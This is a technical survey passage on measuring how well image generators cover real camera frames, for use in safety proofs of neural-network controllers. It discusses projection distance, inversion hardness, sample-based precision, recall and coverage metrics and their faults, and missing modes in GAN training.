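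The projection distance can also be computed exactly for ReLU generators. The generator's input space divides into finitely many regions, and the network acts as a linear map plus a constant in each one. Finding the closest image within a region is therefore a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global minimum. The projection distance is the smallest distance found across all the regions.

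The computation needed to certify the projection distance depends heavily on the number of latents. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 over the taxiing benchmark's latent box has about 26,000 points, and every z in the box is within about 0.007 of one of them. If the image moves by at most L per unit of z, the best grid point overstates the projection distance by at most about 0.007L, so the grid search gives a certified answer. With four latents, a grid with the same spacing and range has about 670 million points. With ten, the number Ma and colleagues use in their main experiments, it has about 10^22. Branch and bound is more efficient than a grid because it discards large pieces of the box early, but each added latent gives it another direction to split.

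### How hard inversion is in the worst case

Inverting a generative network is hard in general because the network can encode logic puzzles. Duman Keles and Hegde (2023) show how to do this with two layers in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of letters satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A or B or not C". Each latent variable stands for one letter, with +1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has one unit per condition, with a weight of −1 for a plain letter, +1 for a negated one, and a bias of −2. If all three parts of the condition are false, the weighted sum is 3 and the unit outputs 1. If any part is true, the sum is at most 1 and the unit outputs 0. The second layer adds these outputs to count the violated conditions. An output of 0, treated as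 the target image, is therefore in the network's range exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This puzzle is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, so no method can invert every such network in polynomial time unless P = NP. Lei and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network can produce a given image exactly is still NP-complete when the network has four layers and its latents can take any real value.

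Duman Keles and Hegde also tried to establish lower bounds on the worst-case running time. With n latents, they derived a bound of about 2^n steps for exact inversion, assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis. For finding an image within a given Euclidean distance, they derived a bound exponential in n, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). ETH states that 3-SAT takes exponential time, and it is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input, and OpenAI announced a similar result in the same week. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports an elementary proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since posted. The strong hypothesis implies ETH, so it is false as well.

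The 2023 bounds have therefore lost their proof, though they may still be true. Lance Fortnow makes the same point about ETH's consequences in general in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that simple enumeration is basically the best way to verify ReLU networks, in terms of how running time grows with the number of inputs. Bounds that tight often rely on ETH too, so this one may need a new proof.

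Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory, so nothing has become faster in practice. The NP-completeness result does not depend on ETH and still stands. But it concerns the worst-case network, and a running time exponential in the number of latents is no obstacle when there are only two.

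### How close the taxiing generator comes to its training frames

Katz and colleagues used this advantage to find the closest generated image to each of the 10,000 X-Plane frames in their training set. They fixed the state at the frame's label and searched for the two latent values that minimise the Euclidean distance. Because the state was fixed, the search could not match a frame with an image generated for a different offset or heading. It could still match the frame with a view from a different point along the runway, since the state omits that position and the latents are meant to account for it. They formulated the problem so that their existing verification tool could solve it. For the bounds on steering, that tool ran branch and bound around DeepZ, an older verifier, until it was within 0.0001 of the true optimum. They do not state a separate tolerance for the distances. If it was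 similar, they measured projection distances almost exactly, whereas a gradient search would have given only upper bounds.

Two small networks were compared as replacements for the convolutional GAN. The supervised one, used in the proof, was trained to reproduce the GAN's output, with a small additional reward for images that the GAN's discriminator accepted. The other was trained adversarially, using only the discriminator's feedback. It suffered mode collapse and seemed to produce only views from between the painted dashes of the centreline, which the discriminator accepted as realistic.

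The supervised network's distances were accordingly smaller and more tightly clustered. Katz and colleagues used the distances to calculate generator recall, here the share of frames within a chosen radius of a generated image, and plotted it against the radius. The supervised network also did better on this measure. The curve gives much more information than an average distance, including the smallest radius ε that covers the whole set, which is where recall reaches 100 per cent. They published the curves without stating that radius, so their safety result still has no numerical allowance.

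They also looked at the frames with the largest distances. For the adversarial network, the closest image to the worst frame was missing large sections of a centreline dash. For the supervised network, the worst frame was near the edge of the state space, and the closest image showed the runway's edge line at a slightly different angle. An image missing part of a dash and one with a tilted line may be equally far from a frame in pixels, so looking at the worst cases is useful as well as counting them.

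The experiment also supports the proof's use of a smaller latent box. Limiting the latents to ±0.8 caused no significant loss of recall, so the images outside that box were apparently not needed to match the training frames. The same check would be useful for the braking benchmark, whose proof allows each latent only ±0.01.

The main weakness is that the test used training images, and a generator can match the frames it learned from but miss new ones. Outright memorisation is unlikely here, since the supervised network has about 232,000 weights and biases and the frames contain 1.28 million pixel values. New frames from the same 200 metres of runway might well have given similar curves. But the training frames all come from one simulator and one short stretch of tarmac, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of coverage on other runways or in other weather. Preprocessing also shifts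 each frame so that its pixels average 0.5, which narrows the differences between images by removing any uniform change in brightness. That step is legitimate because the controller receives the same processed frames, but the distances do not apply to a controller that reads raw images.

Katz and colleagues' adversarial network failed to match whole sections of paint, even though it had a discriminator to learn from. This also bears on Kilcher and colleagues' argument that training a generator to imitate the data should give every training image a good match, because lacking one would be suboptimal.

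### Wong and Kolter's perturbation sets

*Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020), an earlier study outside control, measured distances on held-out images, some of them real photographs. Wong and Kolter wanted image classifiers to withstand changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as fog or different lighting. They trained a generator that takes an image x and latent values z and produces an altered version of x. The perturbation set of x contains all the images the generator produces from x as z ranges over a ball around the origin.

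Their first requirement for such a set, which they call the necessary subset property, is that for any real altered version x̃ of x, the set must contain an image less than δ from x̃. This is cover within δ, except that the generator starts from another picture of the same scene, whereas a camera surrogate starts from the state.

Wong and Kolter used a conditional variational autoencoder and proved that its training objective works towards this property. If the average reconstruction error over a Gaussian distribution of latent values is small, a ball holding 90 per cent of that distribution must contain a point with a small error. The error at that point is at most the average divided by 0.9, because larger errors throughout the ball would make the average higher than it is. A second part of the objective keeps the encoder's distribution close to the one that defines the ball. A GAN's training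 objective offers no comparable bound. In practice the autoencoder's bound does not shrink to zero, as they acknowledge, so they also measured the error.

The search started from the z predicted by the encoder, which sees both x and x̃. If this z fell outside the ball, it was moved back in. The search then ran 50 steps of projected gradient descent, which returns z to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Because the final z is always in the ball, each error is an upper bound on the smallest error achievable within it. The errors below are mean squared differences per pixel, averaged over the test images.

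| Test images | Encoder's guess | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotated, scaled and moved | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR10 images with 12 kinds of corruption | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Photographs under 25 lightings, 125×187 pixels | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| The same, 250×375 pixels | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| The same, 500×750 pixels | 0.060 | 0.009 |

For the largest photographs, the error at the encoder's guess was more than six times the error after the search, so a test that used only the guess would have badly underrated the generator. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour images, the error rose slightly during the search. A search that returns the best point it has visited can't increase the error, so this one probably returned the last point.

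The CIFAR10 corruptions, such as fog, snow and motion blur, are computer effects applied to 10,000 test images. The lighting photographs are real and come from a collection of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. The test used 30 scenes that were not in the generator's training data. A random member of the perturbation set had an error of 0.049, about eight times that of the best match at the same resolution, so the latents capture differences in lighting.

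These results are encouraging, but they do not carry over directly to a camera in a control loop. The generator started from a photograph of the scene and only had to change the light, while the braking generator has to draw the road from a distance value and four latents. The errors are also averages, so they give no ε for the worst photograph. Even the average is large for a verifier, since a colour image of 125×187 pixels has about 70,000 values, and a mean squared error of 0.006 then corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 20.

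Their way of choosing the latent ball is worth copying because they used data to set its size before anyone knew which size would suit a proof. They encoded a separate validation set and made the radius just large enough to include every encoding. For the smallest photographs, with 256 latents, the radius was 17, and more than 90% of random draws from the prior fall inside the ball.

### Searches that leave the latent box

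A search that leaves the proof's latent box can wrongly count a frame as covered. Suppose a proof for the toy generator covered only z between −0.5 and 0.5. The closest image in that range is at z = 0.5, at a distance of 0.81 from the frame. A search over the whole interval would still return z = 0.79, at a distance of 0.70. With ε = 0.75, it would count the frame as covered even though the proof does not apply to it.

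Creswell and Bharath describe two ways to keep z plausible. If the generator was trained on latents drawn uniformly from an interval, they clip z back to that interval after each step. If the latents were Gaussian, they add a penalty for improbable values. Clipping keeps z inside the latent box, provided its limits match those in the proof. A penalty only discourages large values, and a better match can outweigh it, so one still has to check whether the final z is inside the box.

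Shrinking the box can remove whole conditions. Wong and Kolter found that their corruptions lay at different distances from the centre of the latent ball, which had a radius of 28. Cutting the radius to 5 would keep all of the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leave out the fog, frost and snow. A search over the full ball would still find good matches for foggy images that a proof over the smaller ball did not cover.

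A search can also bypass the latents and optimise the values inside the network. The last hidden layer of the taxiing generator has 256 units and feeds 128 pixels. Adjusting those 256 values freely could probably reproduce almost any frame, including frames from another runway, although the two latents can reach only a two-dimensional surface in the space of those values. A match would therefore show that the last layer can output the frame, but not that the generator can produce it from any setting of the latents.

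StyleGAN2, a 2020 generator known for its realistic faces, first turns 512 latent values into another 512 values, then gives a copy of these to every layer of its image network. People who wanted to edit a photograph usually searched for the second set of values directly, and often let each layer have different values. At 1024×1024 pixels there are 18 copies, so letting them differ gave the search 9,216 numbers to adjust. This produces excellent reconstructions, but many of the resulting combinations do not correspond to any setting of the original latents.

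If a generator has enough latents, even a search that stays within them can make its coverage look better than it is. Kilcher and colleagues ran gradient descent on the latents of untrained networks with random weights. The general outline of the target was recognisable after five steps, and the error soon reached a low value. Inverting an untrained network of the same shape is therefore a useful control for any coverage test. If it matches the frames nearly as well, the low distances come from the number of latents rather than from training.

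Diffusion models are an extreme case. A diffusion model that works directly on pixels starts from a noise image as large as its output, so an 8×16 frame has 128 latents. If the model removes noise by a deterministic rule, inversion runs that rule backwards, from the frame to the noise. This returns a noise image for practically any frame, even one nothing like the training data, so the quality of the reconstruction mostly measures how accurately the steps were reversed. People use these inversion methods mainly to edit images, and a good reconstruction does not show that the frame lies in a bounded range. To show that, one would have to check that the noise lies inside a latent box. A verifier would also have to prove the controller safe over the same box.

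### Pixel distance and perceptual distance

All the distances above compare images pixel by pixel. An alternative is to pass both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compare the network's internal responses. This comparison tends to match human judgements of similarity better. Creswell and Bharath argue against using it to test generators. They point to earlier work that used AlexNet, and say the method may fail on images such as handwritten characters because AlexNet was trained on natural photographs. They also object that the result depends partly on what AlexNet learned, when the aim is to measure what the generator learned.

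Their own experiments show that pixel distance also misses some differences. When they inverted held-out pictures of shoes, the closest images they found for a pair of red shoes had the right colour and shape but no laces. Laces take up few pixels, so leaving them out adds little to the distance. The same is true of a distant vehicle in a braking image.

Pixel distance is easier to use in a safety proof than perceptual distance. The set of images within a given pixel distance of the range is easy to describe, so a verifier can check all of them. Perceptual distance is defined by a second network, which the verifier would have to bound along with the generator and the controller. If the proof allows only for pixel differences, a small perceptual distance does not guarantee that the proof covers a frame, because two images with similar responses in AlexNet can still differ in the pixels that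 the controller uses.

The worst frame for Katz and colleagues' supervised generator is a good case for comparing pixel distance with perceptual measures. The closest generated image differed from that frame by a slight tilt of the runway's edge line. Pixel distance exaggerates such differences, because a bright line that moves by one pixel produces errors at both its old and new positions. A perceptual measure might treat the two images as nearly identical. But the controller steers by the angle of the edge line, which shows heading error, so pixel distance, the stricter measure, is safer here.

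The search can still use a perceptual distance, which may help it avoid poor local minima. The pixel distance at any z it finds in the latent box is a valid upper bound on the minimum pixel distance over the box.

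## Precision and recall estimated from samples

Measuring projection distances takes a separate search for every frame. People who build image generators usually use a method that needs less computation. They draw one large sample of generated images and one of real images, compare the two, and report two numbers: generator precision, the share of generated images that count as realistic, and generator recall, the share of real images that count as covered. High recall may provide the evidence a safety proof lacks, depending on what counts as covered.

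### The definition for distributions

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) proposed precision and recall because the usual scores gave only one number. The best known, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), measures the overall distance between the real and generated samples. Two GANs trained on handwritten digits had similar FIDs, 32 and 29, but one produced realistic images of only some digits, while the other produced poor images of what looked like all ten.

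Let P be the distribution of real images and Q the distribution of generated ones. Q has precision α at recall β if

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P  and  Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

for some distributions μ, ν_P and ν_Q. Here μ is a part the two distributions share, ν_P is what the generator misses, and ν_Q is what it adds. Many pairs of α and β can satisfy these equations, so the result is a curve. Suppose 10 per cent of real frames show rain and 90 per cent are dry, while the generator draws rain only 1 per cent of the time but is otherwise perfect. It then has full precision at a recall of 91 per cent, and full recall at a precision of 10 per cent.

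The highest recall on the curve is the probability that a real image lies in the support of Q, the set of images the generator can produce. In the example it is 100 per cent, because the generator sometimes draws rain. This is the end of the curve that matters for a proof, since a verifier checks every image in the range, however rarely random latents would produce it. But a noisy camera frame almost never lies exactly in the range, so the highest recall for raw pixels would be zero.

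Sajjadi and colleagues therefore compare images more coarsely. They pass the real and generated samples through a network trained to classify photographs, sort the results into 20 clusters, and compare the share of each sample in each cluster. At the high-recall end of the curve, a real image counts as covered if its cluster contains any generated image. With only 20 clusters for a whole dataset, two images in the same cluster can be very different.

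### Balls around generated images

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) replaces the clusters with balls whose size adapts to the sample. The method has five steps.

1. Draw 50,000 real images and 50,000 generated ones.
2. Pass each image through VGG-16, another photograph classifier, and keep the 4,096 numbers from its second fully connected layer. These are the image's features.
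3. For each generated image, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour among the other generated images, and place a ball of that radius around it in feature space.
4. Count a real image as covered if it lies in at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images covered.
5. For precision, swap the roles: place the balls around real images and count the generated images inside them.

Raising k enlarges the balls and so increases both scores. A small k leaves gaps between the balls, while a large k makes them cover regions where the generator produces nothing. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3, which in their tests mostly kept the scores from saturating at 0 or 1.

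They also tried features from earlier layers of VGG-16, which retain more of an image's spatial layout. These worked considerably worse, presumably because a sample rarely contains a close match in layout. That is a good reason to ignore layout when rating pictures of faces, but ignoring it is a drawback for the taxiing controller. If the features barely change when the runway edge tilts, a frame can count as covered even though the nearest generated images show a different heading.

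The method works fairly well for its original purpose. BigGAN, a large image generator, had a good FID for pictures of lemons, but its very low recall showed that it missed much of their variety. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also applied truncation to StyleGAN, a face generator. Truncation keeps a generator's inputs near the centre of their distribution, much as a smaller latent box does. Under full truncation, recall was zero and precision was high, and recall rose as they relaxed the truncation. A recall score is therefore relevant to a safety proof only if the generated sample comes from the latent box used in the proof.

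### How one outlier can raise recall

The balls can give a misleading result even in one dimension. Take k = 1 and three generated points, at 0, 1 and 10.

| Generated point | Nearest other generated point | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 to 19 |

If the real points are 3, 5 and 15, all three lie in the ball around 10, so recall is 100 per cent. Their nearest generated points are 2, 4 and 5 away. Removing the outlier at 10 leaves balls that reach only from −1 to 2, so recall drops to 0 per cent, even though 3 and 5 are as close to their nearest generated point as before.

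Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found the same effect in StyleGAN images. They removed the most isolated one-eleventh of the generated images, which tended to be distorted, and then gradually added them back. Recall rose by more than 11 per cent for faces and 15 per cent for bedrooms, relative to its value without them. A generator can therefore improve its recall by producing bad images that are unlike its other images.

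### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues placed the balls around the real images instead. Their coverage score is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image. They proposed replacing precision with density, which is the number of balls that contain each generated image, averaged over the generated images and divided by k, and which can exceed 1.

An advantage of coverage over recall is that a simple formula gives its expected value for a perfect generator. If both samples have the same size and come from the same distribution, each neighbour of a real image is about equally likely to be real or generated. The image is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours in the combined sample are all real, which has a probability of about 1/2^k. The expected coverage is therefore about 0.50 for k = 1 and 0.97 for k = 5, the k that Naeem and colleagues recommend with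 10,000 images in each sample. When Naeem and colleagues drew both samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, coverage was 0.97 but recall was only 0.67. Coverage was also much steadier in the test with isolated images, rising by less than 2 per cent.

But isolated real images now get the large balls. On the line, the ball around 3 runs from 1 to 5, the one around 5 from 3 to 7, and the one around 15 from 5 to 25. With generated points at 0, 1 and 10, the real points 3 and 15 count as covered and 5 does not, even though 15 is farther from its nearest generated point (a distance of 5) than 5 is (a distance of 4). The point 15 is easier to cover because no other real point is near it, which makes its ball larger. A safety proof needs the opposite, because rare frames, such as those taken in low sun, are likely to be isolated in the sample and are also the ones a generator is most likely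 to have missed.

In one test by Naeem and colleagues, recall comes closer than coverage to what is needed to prove that a generator's range includes real images. They simulated a generator that increasingly favours the digit zero. Coverage fell gradually, while recall hardly moved until zeros made up more than 90 per cent of the images. They count this against recall, which is reasonable if the aim is to match the distribution of real images. But a generator that seldom produces a nine can still produce one, so its range may be as complete as before.

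The coverage score can still reveal a latent box that is too small. For a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, Naeem and colleagues limited the latents to a magnitude of 1. Coverage fell from 0.411 to 0.291, while density barely changed (0.208 to 0.205). The restriction therefore reduced the images' variety without making them more realistic.

### Twelve metrics on simple tests

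Several groups have since proposed further variants, usually to fix one fault. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current metrics of this kind are flawed. They ran the tests from the earlier papers, plus some of their own, on six pairs of metrics. The data are artificial, so the correct behaviour is known. Some criteria require only that a score move in the right direction, and others that it come within 0.05 of the correct value. The table gives the number of failures out of 30 criteria, counted from their published results.

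| Pair of metrics | When a real image counts as covered | Failures, precision side | Failures, recall side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved precision and recall (Kynkäänniemi and colleagues) | It lies in a generated image's ball | 19 | 21 |
| Density and coverage (Naeem and colleagues) | Its own ball contains a generated image | 12 | 17 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | Its ball contains the nearest of the more typical generated images | 19 | 21 |
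| Precision cover and recall cover | Its ball contains several generated images | 20 | 17 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | The score is the lower of improved recall and coverage | 20 | 21 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | By degree, depending on how close generated images are | 17 | 20 |

Every metric changed as it should when the generated distribution was a Gaussian that moved away from the real one. None was correct for two cubes that share 20 per cent of their volume, where both precision and recall should be 0.2. The scores also kept changing as both samples grew beyond 1,000 points, so any published value depends partly on the sample size.

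The failure most relevant to driving occurs when two distributions differ greatly in one dimension and are identical in many others. All 12 metrics failed this test. Most of them use plain Euclidean distance, so the many identical dimensions outweigh the one that differs, much as the rest of the road outweighs a distant stopped vehicle.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms, rather than just better than another. A safety proof requires an absolute measure, because a generator may cover more than others do and still miss images that the camera takes.

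They also respond to the objection that toy data are unrealistic. They argue that simple data isolate a single fault and make the right answer known, and that a metric that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. Some tests may also be irrelevant or badly designed, but they consider it very unlikely that removing those tests would make any metric acceptable. For images, two of the tests can be left out because they are meant only for tables of numbers. Without them, recall still fails 19 of 26 criteria and coverage fails 15.

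The strongest objection is that an imperfect metric can be useful. Räisä and colleagues agree, and say they do not expect a useful metric to pass every test. Their criteria are also strict. A metric fails if it behaves well in one and eight dimensions but not in 64. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how wrong a score will be on a given set of images. But anyone who relies on the score has to show that none of the metric's known faults applies, which is hard to do for camera frames.

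The comparison leaves out metrics that produce a whole curve, including the original one by Sajjadi and colleagues. It also leaves out a pair of metrics based on topology, the study of how shapes connect, because the software had not finished running after 30 minutes on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points in two dimensions.

### Distortion in high dimensions

One test places real points on the surface of a sphere and generated points on the surface of another sphere with the same centre but a different radius. The surfaces never touch, so recall should be close to zero once the radii differ enough.

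In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras, two random points on a sphere of radius R are therefore about R√2 apart, and a point at radius r is about √(r² + R²) from a point at radius R. Nearly all pairs are close to these distances, so even a point's nearest neighbours are not much closer. The table applies this approximation to real points at radius 1.

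| | Generated points at radius 0.9 | Generated points at radius 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two generated points | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| Distance between a real and a generated point | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| Distance between two real points | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Recall | about 0% | about 100% |
| Coverage score | about 100% | about 0% |

At radius 1.1, the balls around generated points have a radius of about 1.56, and every real point lies within about 1.49 of a generated one. Recall is therefore close to 100 per cent, although the generator cannot produce any of the real points. The coverage score is wrong in the opposite direction when the generated sphere is smaller. Symmetric recall takes the lower of the two scores, which gets both cases right, but it fails many of the more basic tests. The features of real images probably vary in far fewer than 4,096 independent directions, so the distortion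 should be milder than in this calculation, but it is hard to tell from the score how much milder.

Recall and coverage are both meant to estimate the highest recall on the original curve. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) points out that this value is always 1 for two Gaussians, however far apart they are, because a Gaussian gives some probability to every region. Yet the estimates fall as the Gaussians move apart, which earlier papers had presented as a success. Sykes and colleagues attribute the fall to two flaws that offset each other. The true value is a poor measure of how close the distributions are, and the estimates of it are inaccurate. The thin tails of a distribution affect the true value, but a finite sample contains almost nothing from them.

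They recommend estimating the whole curve and using separate images to build the balls and to compute the score. This compares two distributions better but doesn't help a safety proof much, because the proof depends on the high-recall end of the curve, which is the hardest part to estimate.

### Why sample recall is not coverage of the range

Even a metric that passed all 30 criteria would depend on how often the generator produces each image, because it is estimated from a sample, while a proof covers every image in the range. Suppose a generator has one latent variable, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and shows rain only when it exceeds 0.999. That happens once in 2,000 draws on average, so a sample of 1,000 images has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no rain. The metric may then count real rainy frames as uncovered, although a proof over the whole interval includes the generator's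 rainy images. The metric can also count frames as covered when they are not, because the balls fill the gaps between sampled images, including gaps where the generator produces nothing.

The metrics also pool all real images and all generated ones regardless of state, so a real frame can count as covered because of an image generated for a different state. Computing recall separately for each cell of the state space would solve this in principle, but the taxiing benchmark has only 10,000 frames for 16,384 cells, an average of less than one per cell.

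Coverage also depends on the choice of features. Naeem and colleagues tested a generator of spoken digits by turning the sounds into pictures. Coverage was 0.020 with features from VGG-16 trained on photographs, and 0.653 with 64 features from the same network with random weights. They consider the higher figure more sensible because the generated sounds included a variety of digits. An 8×16 greyscale picture of a runway is also very unlike the photographs VGG-16 was trained on, so the score for a taxiing generator might depend just as heavily on the network. Neither set of features is connected to the controller, which may react to details that both leave out.

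Finally, the result does not include an ε. At 100 per cent recall, each real frame lies in some ball, but the balls differ in size and their radii are distances between features, not pixels. Katz and colleagues' recall curve avoids most of these problems because it uses a fixed pixel radius, the correct state and a search through the latents instead of a sample.

Low recall doesn't prove that frames are uncovered either, since even a perfect generator scored 0.67 in the Gaussian test. Sample-based scores are more useful for comparing versions of a generator using the same features, sample size and k. A sharp drop in recall between versions is a good reason to look at the frames that are no longer covered.

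### What a verifier can prove about generated images

A verifier can bound some properties of generated images over the generator's whole output range, so they do not have to be estimated from a sample. The verification competition has a benchmark for this called cGAN, which uses conditional GANs. Each network joins a generator to its discriminator. The inputs are a requested distance to the vehicle ahead and four latents. The discriminator outputs a score for how real the image looks and an estimate of the distance shown in it. The verifier has to prove that for all inputs in a small range, the estimated distance stays within a slightly wider range around the requested one.

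The generators produce images of 32×32 or 64×64 pixels, and some of them are vision transformers, which are more complicated than the usual convolutional networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT) solved all 21 instances, proving the property in nine and finding counterexamples in 12. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition used a version of the benchmark with eight networks and again 21 instances.

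A counterexample consists of a specific distance and specific latents, so anyone can confirm it by running the network once, but showing that the property holds requires a proof. SobolBox, a 2025 competition tool that samples inputs instead of bounding outputs, also reported that the property held in nine cGAN instances. These networks have only five inputs, which makes sampling fairly thorough, but across the main set of benchmarks SobolBox gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, far more than any other tool.

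The benchmark tests something close to generator precision. Its specifications cover only the distance, but a verifier could bound the realism score in the same way. Both checks use the discriminator's output in place of ground truth. Proving that the discriminator's distance estimate stays near the requested distance shows that the generator and discriminator are consistent with each other, but they may share errors because they trained on the same images.

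Recall is harder to prove, as the two statements show when written out:

- Precision: for every state s and every z in the latent box, the image G(s, z) passes a given test.
- Recall: for every real frame o, taken at state s, some z in the latent box gives ‖o − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

The statement about precision covers the generator's outputs, a set defined by the network's weights and the limits of the latent box, whereas the statement about recall covers all real frames, which nobody can write down. Branch and bound can decide whether a suitable z exists for one frame, but checking 10,000 frames does not prove that one exists for the next. More computing power would not change that. If someone had a complete description of the real frames, the verifier could in principle start from that description, which would remove the main reason for using a generator.

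The safety argument depends on recall because it is weaker when the generator misses real images. Unrealistic images do not weaken it, but proving precision can still make the verifier's task easier. If the generator draws the vehicle at the wrong distance for some latents, the controller's responses to those images widen the bounds on the controller's action. Removing those latents from the box would tighten the bounds, but the removed images may be the closest matches to some real frames, so the projection distances have to be measured again over the smaller box.

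## Missing modes and rare conditions

A real frame can be far from every image the verifier checked for three reasons. The generator may fail to reproduce something that was in its training data, like the taxiing network that produced only views from between the painted dashes. It may be able to produce the frame, but only from latent values outside the box used in the proof. Or the training data may contain nothing like the frame, as with the heavy rain in the simulated braking crash. The remedy is to retrain the generator in the first case, enlarge the latent box in the second, and take more pictures in the third.

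| Problem | What can detect it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Content the generator dropped | Training frames with no close match anywhere in the latent space | Looking at generated images one at a time |
| Content outside the latent box | A close match over the whole latent space but none inside the box | A search or sample that ignores the box |
| Conditions never photographed | New frames taken in those conditions, or a check of what the collection contains | Any test on held-out frames from the same collection |

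If a team films only on dry days and sets aside every fifth run for testing, the test runs are dry too. A generator trained on the rest can match all the test runs closely, and its score will be the same whether or not it can generate rain.

### One run in a thousand

Suppose low sun shines into the lens on one run in 1,000, the glare lasts for the whole run, and the generator never produces images with glare. At 238 frames per run, as in the braking benchmark, 1,000 runs contain 238,000 frames, of which 238 show glare. If the generator covers all the others within ε, recall over frames is 99.9 per cent. But it covers none of the frames in the glare run, so the safety proof does not apply to any part of that run.

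If the same number of misses fell on frames at random, about 21 per cent of runs would contain a miss, usually only one. A car may well survive one bad braking command lasting a twentieth of a second, but twelve seconds of glare could mislead the controller at every step. Recall over frames is 99.9 per cent in both cases, so reports should also give the share of runs in which every frame is covered and the recall within each known condition, which is zero for glare.

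That figure can only be measured if the test set includes glare. A random sample of 200 runs has an 82 per cent chance of containing no glare, and a sample needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of containing any. Filming when the sun is low takes much less work.

The problem remains even with a better sample-based metric. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) describes a test that gradually adds pictures of trucks to the real images while the generated ones contain none. The paper's coverage score correctly falls as trucks are added. But a score that averages over frames can fall only roughly in proportion to the share of real frames the model fails to cover. If that share is 0.1%, the score drops from 1 to about 0.999, which is easy to mistake for noise.

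### Why adversarial training tolerates omissions

Let P be the distribution of real images and Q the distribution of generated ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over real images, and KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q/P) over generated ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares P and Q each with their mixture and averages the two results. The table gives all three divergences, computed with natural logarithms, for two generators that are otherwise perfect.

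| | Never draws glare (0.1% of real frames) | Draws everything, but 0.1% of its images are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | infinite | 0.001 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.001 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.00035 | 0.00035 |

Older generative models were mostly trained by maximum likelihood, which minimises KL(P‖Q) and so penalises omissions heavily. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains that the original GAN objective, with a perfect discriminator, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. Omitting glare then gives a divergence of 0.00035, out of a maximum of 0.69. Most GANs use a variant of that objective, which under the same idealised conditions minimises KL(Q‖P) minus a bounded quantity. This variant penalises impossible images heavily and omissions hardly at all, which is the opposite of what a safety proof needs.

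Li and Malik (2018) point out in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that this explanation assumes access to the true distribution of images, whereas training has only a finite set of examples. Against a finite set, the Jensen–Shannon divergence of any continuous generator is always at its maximum, and KL(Q‖P) is undefined. The table therefore shows a tendency and cannot be used to predict what a particular GAN will drop.

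Two other explanations concern the training procedure. Li and Malik cite a theoretical result that a discriminator of realistic size cannot in general detect missing modes. Eide, Solberg and Kåsen (2020), in *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks*, blame the usual loss, which weights each update towards the generated images that the discriminator scores as least realistic. Changing the weights improved coverage on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

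Li and Malik recommend a return to maximum likelihood, which they say guarantees full recall. This guarantee means only that no training example gets a very low density, which is weaker than having a generated image within ε of each one. A variational autoencoder, for example, often models each pixel as the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise, so every image has some density. With a noise level of 0.1, a frame at a distance of 0.36 from the decoder's output loses about 6.5 units of log-likelihood, and a glare frame at 3.6 loses about 650. If glare appears in one frame in 1,000, it adds only 0.65 to the average loss, so training puts weak pressure on the autoencoder to reduce it.

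### Separate kinds of image and too few latents

The latent box is connected, meaning that a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. A continuous generator therefore has a connected range at each state. The set of real images need not be connected. For example, the vehicle 10 metres ahead may be a van or a hatchback, but never something halfway between.

*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes the resulting trade-off. A generator that covers both vehicles must also produce some images that show neither, and it can produce fewer of these by leaving out one vehicle. *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) proves that, under assumptions about the generator and the latent distribution, some minimum share of the generated images must fall outside the real clusters.

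For a proof, it is better to keep both vehicles and accept the images in between. Training can confine those images to a small part of the latent space, but the generator's output then changes very quickly there. If a van turns into a hatchback while one latent moves by 0.01, the verifier has to split that interval finely to get useful bounds.

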